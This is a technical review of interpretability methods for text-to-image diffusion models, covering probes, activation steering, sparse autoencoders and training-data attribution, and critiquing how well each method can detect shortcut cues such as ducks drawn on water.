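The researchers generated 1,000 images and discarded those that were corrupted, explicit or without depth, such as comic art, along with any in which their labelling program found no main object. Of the remaining 617 images, they used 246 for training and 371 for testing. Distances in a generated scene can't be measured, so the labels came from two other models. TRACER outlined the main object, and MiDaS estimated the depth.

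They trained a separate probe for each of 16 self-attention layers, where image regions exchange information, at each of 15 denoising steps. Some of these layers divide the picture into only 16 by 16 regions, with 1,280 numbers for each, so they had to enlarge the probes' estimates to the full 512 by 512 pixels.

In the table, overlap is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1. Depth error is the typical difference between the probe's depth map and the one from MiDaS, so lower is better.

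| Source of the activations | Overlap, step 5 | Overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| The same network with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |
| Image decoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The network with random weights controls for the possibility that a probe, with so many numbers to choose from, finds a combination that fits by chance. Even the random network's best layer did far worse than the trained network, so the information depends on what Stable Diffusion learned. A tougher comparison would be to outline the same central area in every picture. That might beat 0.30 if most main objects are large and central, though it could hardly reach 0.85.

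The image decoder, which turns the compressed picture into pixels, serves as a different control. If the object could have been detected equally well from the decoder's activations, the probe on the diffusion network might only have been picking up what was already plain in the compressed picture. At step 5, almost nothing could be detected from the decoder's activations, while the probe on the diffusion network had nearly reached its final score. TRACER and MiDaS also failed on the noisy pictures from early steps, but this is weaker evidence because neither was designed for noise.

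### Moving an object through the probe

An accurate probe shows that a network contains information, but that information may never affect the picture. Chen and colleagues tested for an effect with an intervention, using their probes to change the activations and then checking whether the picture changed to match.

To move an object, they shifted its outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically and used the result as a target. They then interrupted the model during denoising and adjusted its activations until the probe's output matched the target. In simplified form, each adjustment was

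a ← a − η · ∂L(probe(a), target) / ∂a

where L measures the mismatch and η is the step size. The prompt, the starting noise and the weights of both the generator and the probe stayed the same. The researchers changed only the first five denoising steps, because later changes could no longer move the object.

They made five targets for each test image, or 1,855 in total. The median overlap between the target and the main object was 0.69 in the new pictures, compared with a baseline of 0.46 in the originals. For depth, they shifted the whole depth map in the same way and changed the first three steps. The median error was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures.

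In a simplified example, a square object 325 pixels wide that is moved 105 pixels both horizontally and vertically overlaps its old position by 0.46. An overlap of 0.69 with the target could mean that the object stopped about 55 pixels short in each direction, roughly halfway, or that it reached the target with a different outline. The interventions therefore had a clear effect but didn't give exact control.

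The baseline uses no intervention, rather than a random disturbance of the same size. But a random disturbance would be unlikely to move objects towards a chosen target, so the results are good evidence that Stable Diffusion uses what the probes found. Some doubt remains because a strong intervention can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

The probes may have detected more than depth. In photographs, the main object is often sharp and the background blurred, so a probe trained to find the object could partly be detecting sharpness. Chen and colleagues also added a second object to some scenes and moved it further away by changing the depth representation. In two of their examples, the added object became blurred as well as more distant. Stable Diffusion may therefore represent depth and blur together, as it might if the two were correlated in its training photographs. The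 probes could be tested on pictures with a sharp background and a blurred foreground, where blur doesn't indicate distance.

The same technique could test for a shortcut directly. In the duck example, an experimenter could train a probe to distinguish water from land, then push the activations from water to land while keeping the prompt "a duck". Model A should draw a duck on land, while Model B should draw a hen, because Model B's choice of bird depends on the setting. The experimenter would have to train the probe on pictures in which ducks and hens appear equally often in both settings. Otherwise its weights for "land" might also include features of hens, and pushing the activations in that direction could make even Model A draw a hen.

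### Shortcuts in the probe and its labels

A probe is a model trained on examples, so it can take shortcuts too. If researchers trained a probe to tell ducks from hens on the invented set of 1,000 photographs, a probe that read only the background would be right 900 times and wrong for every duck on land and every hen on water. Its 90 percent accuracy would not show whether the generator represents ducks. Comparing the result with a probe of the network with random weights wouldn't reveal the mistake, because only the trained network might represent water clearly. Researchers would have to train the probe on pictures that show each bird equally often on land and on water, or test it only on the unusual combinations.

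The labels can also introduce shortcuts. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) studied MonoDepth, a network that estimates depth from a single photograph. The network estimated the distance to obstacles from their vertical position in the image rather than their apparent size. This worked even for obstacles absent from its training data, as long as they had a strong edge where they met the ground. MiDaS, a different model, may not behave this way. If it did, a probe could match its labels well by detecting vertical position in the image.

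Labels from people or measuring instruments avoid that problem. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), noise was added to real photographs that already had labels, and the photographs were run through Stable Diffusion. The researchers then trained linear classifiers to answer questions about two regions of a photograph, such as whether one was the other's shadow. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct pair above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

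| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is further away? | 99.6 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Are they an object and its shadow? | 95.4 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 84.8 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Are they the same material? | 83.6 | 78.7 | 65.5 |

Stable Diffusion evidently contains information about light and shadow. But OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP that can't generate images, did almost as well on shadows. An object's shadow is usually close to it, so picking the nearest shadow would answer many of these questions correctly. Things higher up in an indoor photograph are often further away, so height could also be a shortcut for judging depth. The scores don't show how much of the success came from position.

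In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) took precautions against such rules when they probed 20 vision models for six signs of depth, including shadows, perspective and the way a texture looks finer in the distance. For the texture test, they flipped the pictures at random so that the higher region wasn't always the more distant one. They also designed a baseline to check that the outlines of the regions weren't enough to solve the tasks. Stable Diffusion ranked among the top five models overall. They mostly used small non-linear probes because these scored higher than linear ones, but non-linear probes can also do more of the computation themselves.

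None of these tests shows that Stable Diffusion uses the information when it generates an image. Han and colleagues found that some newer models produced palaces with shadows pointing the wrong way. A model might connect shadows with objects in a real photograph and still place the shadows badly in a new picture.

The prompt is another source of error. If it contains the word "duck", cross-attention carries information about that word into the image regions, where a probe may read it. The probe could then report a duck even when Model B draws a hen in response to "a duck on land". Zhan and colleagues prevented this by using an empty prompt. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) similarly gives newer models no class label when testing whether probes can identify what a noisy picture shows. It also trains separate probes for each noise level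 and others on the input, which helps to distinguish what the network computed from what was already easy to read in the input.

### Pictures from inside the text encoder

The probes so far examined the image network, but a prompt can go wrong before it gets there. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, found a way to inspect the text encoder without training a probe. A text encoder processes the prompt in a series of layers, and the image network normally receives only the final result. They took the output of an earlier layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation step, and generated a picture from that:

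image = Diff(norm(h_l))

where h_l is the representation of the prompt after layer l, and Diff is the unchanged image network. They did this with every fourth layer of two models, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a version of CLIP, and Deep Floyd, which uses a language model called T5. People and GPT-4V judged the pictures.

For prompts that the models eventually got right, early layers represented the concepts but not how they related to each other. For "A cake on a cloud", Deep Floyd's layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, and layer 20 produced a cake with clouds for frosting. Only the final layer put the cake on a cloud. Single objects usually appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between 20 and 24.

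The method may partly explain the missing relations. The image network learned to interpret only the final layer, so an early layer could contain the relation between cake and cloud in a form the image network can't use. When the correct object does appear, the evidence is stronger, because the generator itself could draw it from that layer.

Final pictures were wrong for 10 to 25 percent of prompts in most categories, and more often for prompts with two coloured objects. For simpler prompts about a relation or one coloured object, a picture from an earlier layer was correct in about 80 percent of the failures. Toker and colleagues give an example in which a red oak tree and a green car appeared correctly in the picture from a middle layer but not in the final one.

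However, Deep Floyd had six chances to succeed at an earlier layer and only one at the end. If each earlier layer had an independent one-in-four chance of producing a correct picture, 82 percent of the failures would include an earlier success. The layers aren't independent, so this comparison is rough, but it shows that some early successes could be luck. Failures with rare animals and famous people seldom had an earlier success, which suggests that the encoder had too little information about them.

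Toker and colleagues looked more closely at pairs of coloured objects whose prompts failed at least three quarters of the time. They separated cases in which an object never had the right colour from cases in which both objects had the right colour at some layer.

| Model | At least one object never had the right colour | Both objects had the right colour at some layer |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Floyd | 40% | 60% |
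| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 70% | 30% |

The prompt "A green cat and a blue rocket" belongs in the right-hand column. Earlier layers produced a green cat and a blue rocket separately, but the final layer didn't combine them. With "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer. Toker and colleagues suggest that the phrase "black bear" was common in the training data, so the word "black" makes the model more likely to produce a black bear. If so, the model is using the colour as a shortcut cue.

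But the prompt also includes a black bird, and its colour may have spread to the bear for reasons unrelated to black bears. An experimenter could test this by comparing "a black bird and a green bear" with "a black bird and a green fox". If the bear turned black much more often than the fox, the association with black bears would be the better explanation.

### Spatial relations in diffusion transformers

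The cake and cloud examples suggest that text encoders combine relations with objects late. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) examined how an image network uses the encoder's output in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 pictures of two shapes, with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". They compared several text encoders, including T5 and one that assigned each word a fixed random vector and marked the word's position.

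With random vectors, one attention head read the relation word and marked where the first object belonged, and another read the name of the shape. Blocking the first head's access to the relation word reduced the share of correctly arranged pictures from 67 to 33 percent. Blocking other heads had almost no effect.

With T5, blocking the relation word barely affected accuracy, but blocking the second shape word reduced it by 50 percent because T5 had already mixed the relation into that word's vector. The researchers confirmed this using a method much like a linear probe in reverse, predicting the second shape word's vector from the relation, the two shapes and the second shape's colour. The relation accounted for 12.1 percent of the variation in T5's vectors, and for 21.3 percent after the image network's first processing step. When they subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three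 times the part for "lower right", the objects in their examples moved accordingly, while shapes and colours stayed the same.

A probe of the relation word alone could easily have misled the researchers. It would have detected the relation, because the word contains it, but this model hardly used that word directly.

The route through the second shape word had a weakness, which appeared when the researchers added "the" before a shape word, something the training captions never did. The table gives the percentage of pictures with the correct arrangement after this change.

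| Text encoder | "square is above circle" | "square is above the circle" |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 84 | 86 |
| T5 | 81 | 50 |
| CLIP | 76 | 78 |

With T5, the model still drew the right shapes and colours, but it placed the first object an average of about 34 pixels too far left in a 128-pixel-wide image. Adding "the" changed the second shape word's vector in a direction that the image network used as a signal for a spatial relation. The failure resembles a shortcut because the model relied on a signal that matched the relation in its training captions but not in slightly different ones.

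Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to reading the relation and the object from a single word. But the CLIP version also relied mainly on the second shape word and hardly needed the relation word, and adding "the" did it no harm. Relying on the shape word therefore isn't enough to cause the failure, which must also depend on how T5 represents the altered sentence.

A short test of PixArt-Sigma, a released diffusion transformer, gave a different result. In the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information was in the relation word, with some in the nouns. This prompt had the highest accuracy, so other prompts may work differently. Only 8 of 30 object pairs gave meaningful results, partly because some objects tended to appear on the same side regardless of the prompt. This tendency could come from a correlation in the training images, which the test didn't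 examine.

### Counting, and the limits of a chosen question

A picture with the wrong number of objects also doesn't show why the model failed. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) reports that every model tested had trouble drawing the requested number of objects, from 1 to 15, in categories such as fruit, furniture and animals. A model might have lost the number, or it might represent the number internally but fail to arrange that many objects.

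In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) looked inside the diffusion transformer FLUX.1 schnell for the causes of several kinds of error, including counting errors. They used transcoders, networks that approximate one step of a model's computation with a small number of active features, to trace which earlier features contributed to a later one. They then strengthened or weakened features during generation to see how the picture changed.

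A probe could test whether a model still represents the requested number of objects. But a probe trained to distinguish prompts for two objects from prompts for five could succeed by detecting a rough quantity such as "few" or "several", so its success would not show that the model represents the exact number. A better test would train the probe to distinguish prompts for four, five and six objects, then check whether changing the activations it uses changes the number of objects in the image by one.

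A probe detects only the concept it was trained to detect. A probe for water would not detect reeds, even if reeds had a stronger influence on which bird the model drew. Researchers can partly control for this by training probes for several possible cues and intervening on each, but they still have to think of the cues first. Diffusion Lens is less restricted because a viewer may notice something unexpected in the intermediate pictures. Methods that discover features without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, go further by producing a list of features before anyone has decided what to look for.

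## Sparse autoencoders inside the generator

Bohacek and colleagues applied their sparse autoencoder (SAE) to finished pictures. Other researchers train SAEs on activations from the generator itself, which lets them change a feature while the picture is forming.

### From activations to features

Researchers first choose a layer and one or more denoising steps, generate many pictures, and save the activations for every region. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can draw a picture in a single step. They ran 1.5 million prompts and saved what each of four blocks of layers added to the model's activations. Each picture had 16 by 16 regions, so they collected 384 million lists of numbers per block.

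An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns each list x into a longer list z of feature strengths, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so apart from the constant b_dec, the rebuilt list x̂ is a sum of directions multiplied by their strengths. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the standard loss as

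L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths, so training favours explanations that use few features. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Surkov and colleagues used a variant called TopK, which keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Their best SAEs had 5,120 features per block, of which at most 160 could be active in any region.

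Training doesn't give the features names. Researchers usually look at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly, or ask a language model what those pictures have in common. That only shows what accompanies the feature, so they also intervene:

a′(p) = a(p) + α · M(p) · f

Here a(p) is the list of activations for region p, f is the feature's direction, and α is the strength of the change. M(p) is 1 in the area to be changed and 0 elsewhere. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one weakens it. The model then generates the picture again from the same prompt and starting noise.

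Guidance combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. When Surkov and colleagues added a feature to both, its effects partly cancelled out, so they added it to the first and subtracted it from the second.

### How an unsuspected cue could turn up

In the duck example, a researcher could list the features that are more active for "a duck" than for "a hen". The list might include a feature for reeds, a cue that nobody had thought to test and that a probe for water would have missed. But the list might be the same for Model A, which only reproduces the correlation, and Model B, which has the shortcut. To tell the models apart, the researcher would have to change the reeds feature and see whether the bird changed too.

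The sparsity constraint can also merge a concept and its cue into one feature. Suppose a region's activations contain one unit of a "duck" direction and one unit of a "water" direction, at right angles to each other. Two separate features would have a total strength of 2. A single "duck on water" feature of the same unit length would give the same reconstruction with a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. When nine in ten ducks sit on water, the loss can therefore favour the merged feature even if the generator represents duck and water separately.

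Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, found a feature in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that was active mostly in beach pictures showing both sea and sand. The feature could reflect how the generator represents beaches, or just how the sparse autoencoder summarised a common combination.

The way researchers name features can also hide a cue. Tinaz and colleagues used other models to detect and outline objects in 40,000 generated pictures, and gave a feature an object's name if their areas overlapped by more than half. This works for palm trees but not for evening light or traces of JPEG compression, which have no outline to match.

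Olson and colleagues started instead from each feature's effect on the images. They trained an SAE on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, amplified one feature at a time, and used a vision-language model to describe the changes in the images with keywords such as "desert", "neon" and "elderly". This could reveal unexpected effects, but they tested only about a tenth of the features, those active on nouns, adjectives or adverbs in captions.

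To check the keywords, they used CLIP to measure how well pictures matched text. The changed pictures scored 0.216 with their original prompts, compared with 0.264 for the unchanged pictures. Adding the keyword to the prompt raised the changed pictures' score to 0.228, but without the unchanged pictures' score for the longer prompts, it isn't clear how much of this increase came from the intervention.

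### Timing and simpler alternatives

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of denoising. They could use the features active at the first step to predict roughly where objects would appear, even though the model's output at that point contained nothing recognisable. The predicted and actual areas overlapped by about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then tried to move a bee, a book or a dog into one quarter of the picture, which worked early in denoising but not later. In one picture, amplifying the "book" feature midway turned a teacup into a book while the original large book stayed where it was. Amplifying a "cartoon" feature changed the layout at the beginning, produced a cartoon style in the middle, and affected only fine texture at the end. Because each stage had its own SAE, they had to match features between stages by how similar their names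 were, so imperfect matches may explain some of the difference between stages.

Surkov and colleagues found more stability across denoising steps. Their SAEs, trained on one-step generation, also worked on SDXL Turbo with four steps and on the original SDXL with 20. The set of active features settled quickly and then changed little between steps. Both findings can be true, because a feature may stay active long after changing it stops having much effect. For example, removing a water feature in the middle of denoising might leave the bird unchanged simply because the layout was already fixed.

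*SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single SAE for many layers and all denoising steps, which makes features easier to track across them. It reports that traces of an erased concept can remain and that another concept can take its place. So if the model generates a duck even after one water feature is removed, it may still be using water through other features.

To compare SAE features with simpler methods, Surkov and colleagues generated 296 pairs of pictures in nine categories. The pictures in each pair came from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". They moved features from one picture's activations into the other's, then measured how closely the result matched the new prompt and how much else changed.

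SAE features did better than both the model's individual neurons and direct copying of activations in every category except deleting an object, where the object often just moved to another part of the picture. They did better at changing the background, which is closer to what a test of ducks on land would need. Still, Surkov and colleagues describe direct copying, which requires no SAE, as "highly effective".

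### Dictionaries with unused features

Larger generators made SAE training harder. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1. In their first SAEs, more than 99 percent of the features were dead, meaning they were almost never active. A few dimensions contained most of the variation in the model's activations, so an SAE could explain over 60 percent of the variation while ignoring nearly all the other dimensions. After they rescaled the activations to give every dimension equal variation, fewer than 30 percent of the features were dead.

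They then had a vision-language model describe each feature from the pictures that activated it, and tested whether the description could identify further examples. SAE features did better than the image generator's individual neurons, as did features from a second method, ITDA, which builds its set of features from actual activations instead of training an encoder. The two methods got similar scores, but SAE features tended to represent objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA features tended to represent colours, textures and regions. The choice of method can therefore affect whether a suspicious cue appears among the features.

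Changing a feature had limited effects. An anime-style feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues amplified features only in the first five of seven steps, because amplifying them in all seven caused visible flaws. Weakening a feature removed only small details, which is a serious limitation for researchers studying shortcuts, who often need to remove a cue such as a whole pond.

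Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, combining five layers with three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. One SAE's reconstructions explained 99.97 percent of the variance in the activations, but it used only 1.5 percent of its features. In a sample of its features, just 0.5 percent were active in at least 64 different pictures, the minimum Xu and colleagues required before trying to identify a feature. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a complete list of features, and the 64-picture minimum would also exclude a cue that appeared only rarely.

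Each of the 150 combinations of settings (2 × 5 × 3 × 5) had only one SAE, so the results don't show how much two SAEs with identical settings would differ. Bohacek and colleagues noted that such differences can be large, so anyone who finds a "reeds" feature should check that it reappears when they train the SAE again.

Xu and colleagues tested steering on 1,000 cases in which part of a picture had to change, such as making a dress red. A program chose one feature by comparing the text "red dress" with the pictures that activated each feature, and added that feature's direction only in the area of the dress. The table gives the best SAE for each generator. "Activation difference" is a direction computed from a picture made with the original prompt and one made with the new prompt. "Gain" measures how much better the area matches the text, and "side effects" measures changes elsewhere in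 the picture. Xu and colleagues multiplied both scores by 1,000. For SANA, they reused the SAEs from SANA-Sprint, a one-step model trained to imitate SANA.

| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | Side effects | Nitro: gain | Side effects | SANA: gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 | 36.4 | 289.6 | 39.3 | 421.1 |
| Activation difference | 38.8 | 147.4 | 29.0 | 59.5 | 34.8 | 219.2 |
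| One SAE feature | 33.4 | 165.6 | 22.6 | 54.3 | 30.0 | 242.0 |

A single feature achieved 78 to 86 percent of the gain from the activation difference, even though its direction was chosen from text alone. The researchers selected the strength that gave the highest gain in each case, so one fixed strength would probably achieve less. On SANA-Sprint and SANA, the activation difference also had fewer side effects. Computing it requires an image made with the new prompt, but anyone who already suspects a cue can make one. The SAE's main advantage is therefore finding possible cues, and simpler methods may be better for testing them.

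### Gender directions for professions

Of these studies, *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), comes closest to examining a real spurious correlation. They trained SAEs on the second-to-last layer of the text encoders from four versions of Stable Diffusion. The training texts were 257,478 short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, each labelled with one of 28 professions and a gender that the dataset's creators had inferred from pronouns.

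For each profession, the researchers averaged the feature strengths for men and for women and subtracted one average from the other:

Δ = μ_men − μ_women

When a prompt named a profession, they shifted the activations x for that word:

x′ = x + W_dec · (γ · Δ)

where γ is a small negative number. For professions outside the dataset, they used a weighted mixture of the known directions.

The test used ten generated pictures for each of 83 professions, from prompts such as "a photo of a person who works as a plumber", and another model, BLIP-2, classified the gender in each picture. *Skew* is the percentage of pictures that show the more common gender, averaged over the professions. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it fell from 85.18 to 83.49, a difference of 14 pictures out of 830, some of which could be due to chance. Most of the imbalance remained, since a model that drew men and women with equal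 probability would score about 62. That baseline is above 50 because ten random pictures rarely split evenly.

The effect on image quality also varied. The Inception Score, which is higher for clear and varied pictures, fell slightly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 16.10 to 15.72, and stayed almost the same on 1.5 and 2.1. On SDXL, where the researchers report a larger reduction in skew (over 6 percent), it fell by about a quarter, from 13.79 to 10.25. They nevertheless conclude that the method doesn't significantly affect quality. CLIP's measure of how well pictures match their prompts did stay about the same.

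One of their own comparisons raises doubts about whether the gender contrast was responsible. They tried a direction that averaged the features for men and women instead of subtracting them, so it represented the profession more than the difference between genders. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this direction gave a skew of 81.52, about the same as the 81.93 from the gender direction. But on version 1.4 it gave 84.94, close to the unchanged model, so the gender contrast may have mattered there.

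The SAE may not have been necessary, either. Its decoder is linear, so decoding the difference between two averages is the same as subtracting the average reconstructions:

W_dec · Δ = (average x̂ for men) − (average x̂ for women)

If the reconstructions are accurate, this nearly equals the difference between the original activations, which anyone could compute without an SAE. Testing the two directions side by side would show whether the SAE adds anything.

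The study doesn't demonstrate a shortcut. When the prompt said "a man" or "a woman", the unchanged Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the wrong gender in only 0.84 percent of pictures, so the prompt could easily override the association with the profession. The skew for "a person" shows that gender and profession were correlated in the generated pictures. Without the gender proportions in the generator's training images, nobody can tell whether the model reproduced or exaggerated that correlation.

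Detecting a shortcut would also require testing whether the model relies on gender to depict the profession. If it relied on femininity to depict a nurse, a man described as a nurse should look less like one, and reducing the gender direction should make the profession harder to recognise. Wu and colleagues measured gender but not whether people could still identify the profession. Their method also needed gender labels to find the direction, so it does not show an SAE revealing an unsuspected cue. *CASL* (2026) has the same limitation because it uses labels to match SAE features to concepts.

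### When a concept isn't a single direction

All these interventions assume that adding more of one direction produces more of one concept. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested this in FLUX.1 with concepts that have a natural order. For hair, they kept the starting noise and the rest of the prompt the same but changed the description from "straight" to "slightly wavy", "wavy", "curly" and "coily". If curliness were a single direction, the activations for the three middle descriptions would lie on the straight line between the first and the last.

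The middle descriptions lay well away from the line for every concept, always scoring above 0.4 and usually above 0.7 on a scale where 0 means on the line and 1 means at right angles to it. Part of this deviation might come from the wording, since "preteen" and "middle-aged" differ in more than the age they describe.

Butt and colleagues then fitted a curve, γ, through the activations for all five descriptions. A small network e estimates where the current activations x lie along the curve, and steering moves them by a distance α from there:

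x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If the curve is a straight line with direction w, this reduces to the ordinary method, x′ = x + α · w. In the table, FID compares the steered pictures with ones made by prompting for each description directly. "Unexplained" is the share of the change in activations that the line or curve does not capture. Lower is better for both.

| Model | FID, line | FID, curve | Unexplained, line | Unexplained, curve |
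|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell, 1 step | 47.9 | 28.6 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, 4 steps | 38.2 | 28.3 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 46.7 | 33.8 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

As the strength increased, the straight direction tended to leave hair straight and then suddenly make it curly, while the curve produced wavy hair in between. The straight direction's higher FID suggests that it also pushed pictures outside the model's normal range. The curve is still a rough description, since it left almost half of the change unexplained.

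These results count against treating one direction as a whole concept, but they don't rule out SAEs. An SAE could have one feature for wavy hair and another for coily hair, and together these could trace the concept's curve. Changing only one feature would then change only part of the concept. Butt and colleagues describe linearity as a local approximation, which suggests that small changes are safer than large ones.

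Pushing a generator's activations too far can cause a false positive in a shortcut test. If an experimenter pushed the background strongly from water towards land and the duck turned into something like a hen, the model might be relying on a shortcut, or the push might have produced activations that never occur in normal use. Pushing equally hard in random directions would help to distinguish the two. If the duck often changed then as well, it would be doubtful that the duck depends on the water.

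### The missing blind test

None of the SAE studies in this section planted a cue in a generator's training data and then asked people who didn't know the cue to find it with an SAE. Such a study may exist elsewhere. Without one, it is unclear how often the method would find a real shortcut or report one that isn't there.

The coloured digits that Gaudi and colleagues used would be a convenient starting point. Researchers could train one generator on digits with planted colours and another on digits that appear equally often in every colour, then train several SAEs on each. People who didn't know which generator was which would examine the features, name any suspected cues, and test them by intervention. Their successes on the first generator would count only to the extent that they exceeded their false alarms on the second.

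Colour would be an easy case, because anyone can see it in the pictures without an SAE. A harder test would be to plant a faint compression pattern like the ones Stojnić and colleagues used. The first generator would also need a separate check for whether it had learned a shortcut, since Gaudi and colleagues' model drew unusual pairs almost perfectly when its training data contained a few of each.

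## Tracing a cue to the training images

A sparse autoencoder may show that a generator has a feature for reeds behind ducks, but it can't identify the photographs from which the generator learned to draw them. Developers use training-data attribution to look for the images they would have to remove from the training data to make such a cue disappear from generated pictures.

### Retraining without the suspects

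*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of training images as influential for a generated picture if a model retrained from scratch without them can no longer reproduce it. The original and retrained models receive the same prompt and starting noise. Two diffusion models trained on the same data tend to produce similar pictures from the same noise (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023, *The Journey, Not the Destination*), so a large difference suggests that the removed images influenced the picture.

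This test takes too much computing time to use as a search method. Wang and colleagues used a fairly small model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs from the MS COCO collection, and training it took about 16 hours. Retraining it without each photograph in turn would take about 1.9 million hours, or more than 200 years, and large text-to-image models are trained on far more images.

Testing photographs one at a time would also miss most of what produces a cue. Suppose a generator puts ducks on water exactly as often as its training data does. In the invented data, 450 of the 500 duck photographs show water, so removing one of them lowers the share of generated ducks on water from 90 to 89.98 percent. Removing all 450 would lower it to zero, but adding up their individual effects would predict a drop of only 9 points, to 81 percent. Removing the first photograph makes almost no difference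 because 449 others also show water, while removing the last has about 100 times the effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scoring images individually misses such interactions.

### Scores from gradients

To avoid retraining, researchers estimate how much a measure f of the model's output, usually the loss on the generated picture x, depends on each training image i. Georgiev and colleagues write the estimate as

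score(i) ≈ (θ − θ₋ᵢ) · ∇f(x; θ)

where θ is the model's weights and θ₋ᵢ the weights it would have without image i. The gradient ∇f gives the effect of a small change in each weight on f, and a program can compute it directly. Finding θ₋ᵢ exactly would require retraining. TRAK, a method originally designed for classifiers, estimates the change from the gradient of the training loss on image i. For diffusion models, the formula becomes, in simplified form,

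score(i) ≈ φ(x)ᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φ(xᵢ)

Here φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on image x, compressed by a random projection, and Φ contains the compressed gradients of all the training images. A training image gets a high score if learning from it changes the weights in a direction that also matters for the generated image. The middle term reduces the influence of directions that many training images share. As *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) explains, the result approximates the effect of leaving out a single training image.

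Researchers usually compare such methods by the *linear datamodelling score* (LDS). They retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data and measure each retrained model's loss on the generated picture. They predict that loss by adding up the attribution scores of the images in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, so 100 percent means the two rankings match exactly. Georgiev and colleagues used 100 random halves of each dataset and trained five models on each half.

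The table gives LDS values, in percent, from *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023). CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-2 is a subset with two of those classes, and ArtBench-2 contains paintings. The similarity methods rank training images by how much they resemble the generated image.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 |
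|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 5.44 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| CLIP similarity | 4.01 | 1.69 | 8.66 |
| TRAK | 15.87 | 10.33 | 20.02 |
| D-TRAK | 25.67 | 16.11 | 26.53 |

Even the best method, D-TRAK, only roughly predicted the effect of changing the training data. Randomness in training keeps any method below 100 percent, but the scores also fell from CIFAR-2 to the larger CIFAR-10, which is discouraging for models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

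A good LDS would also not show whether a method could predict what makes a cue like water disappear. In a random half of the duck photographs, about nine in ten ducks would still sit on water, so the retrained models would differ little in how often they drew it.

### A better score without a better theory

Zheng and colleagues found D-TRAK partly by luck. TRAK uses the gradient of the usual training loss, ‖ε − ε_θ‖², while D-TRAK uses the gradient of ‖ε_θ‖². This measures only the size of the predicted noise, so it seems a strange way to find out what the model learned from an image.

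Other odd choices also did well. In a preliminary comparison on CIFAR-2, a version based on the plain average of the predicted noise reached an LDS of 20.82 percent, compared with 12.05 for the training loss and 3.83 for the ELBO, a bound on the probability the model assigns to an image. Zheng and colleagues also blended the formulas for TRAK and D-TRAK in different proportions and extrapolated past TRAK, away from D-TRAK. TRAK itself performed worst. They suggest that D-TRAK's gradient retains more information about how the weights affect the prediction, but don't claim to have a satisfactory explanation.

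D-TRAK also outperformed TRAK in a retraining test. After the 1,000 highest-scoring images for a generated painting were removed, the retrained model's version had a median CLIP similarity to the original of 0.769 with D-TRAK and 0.840 with TRAK. Lower similarity is better because the aim is to find the images whose removal changes the picture.

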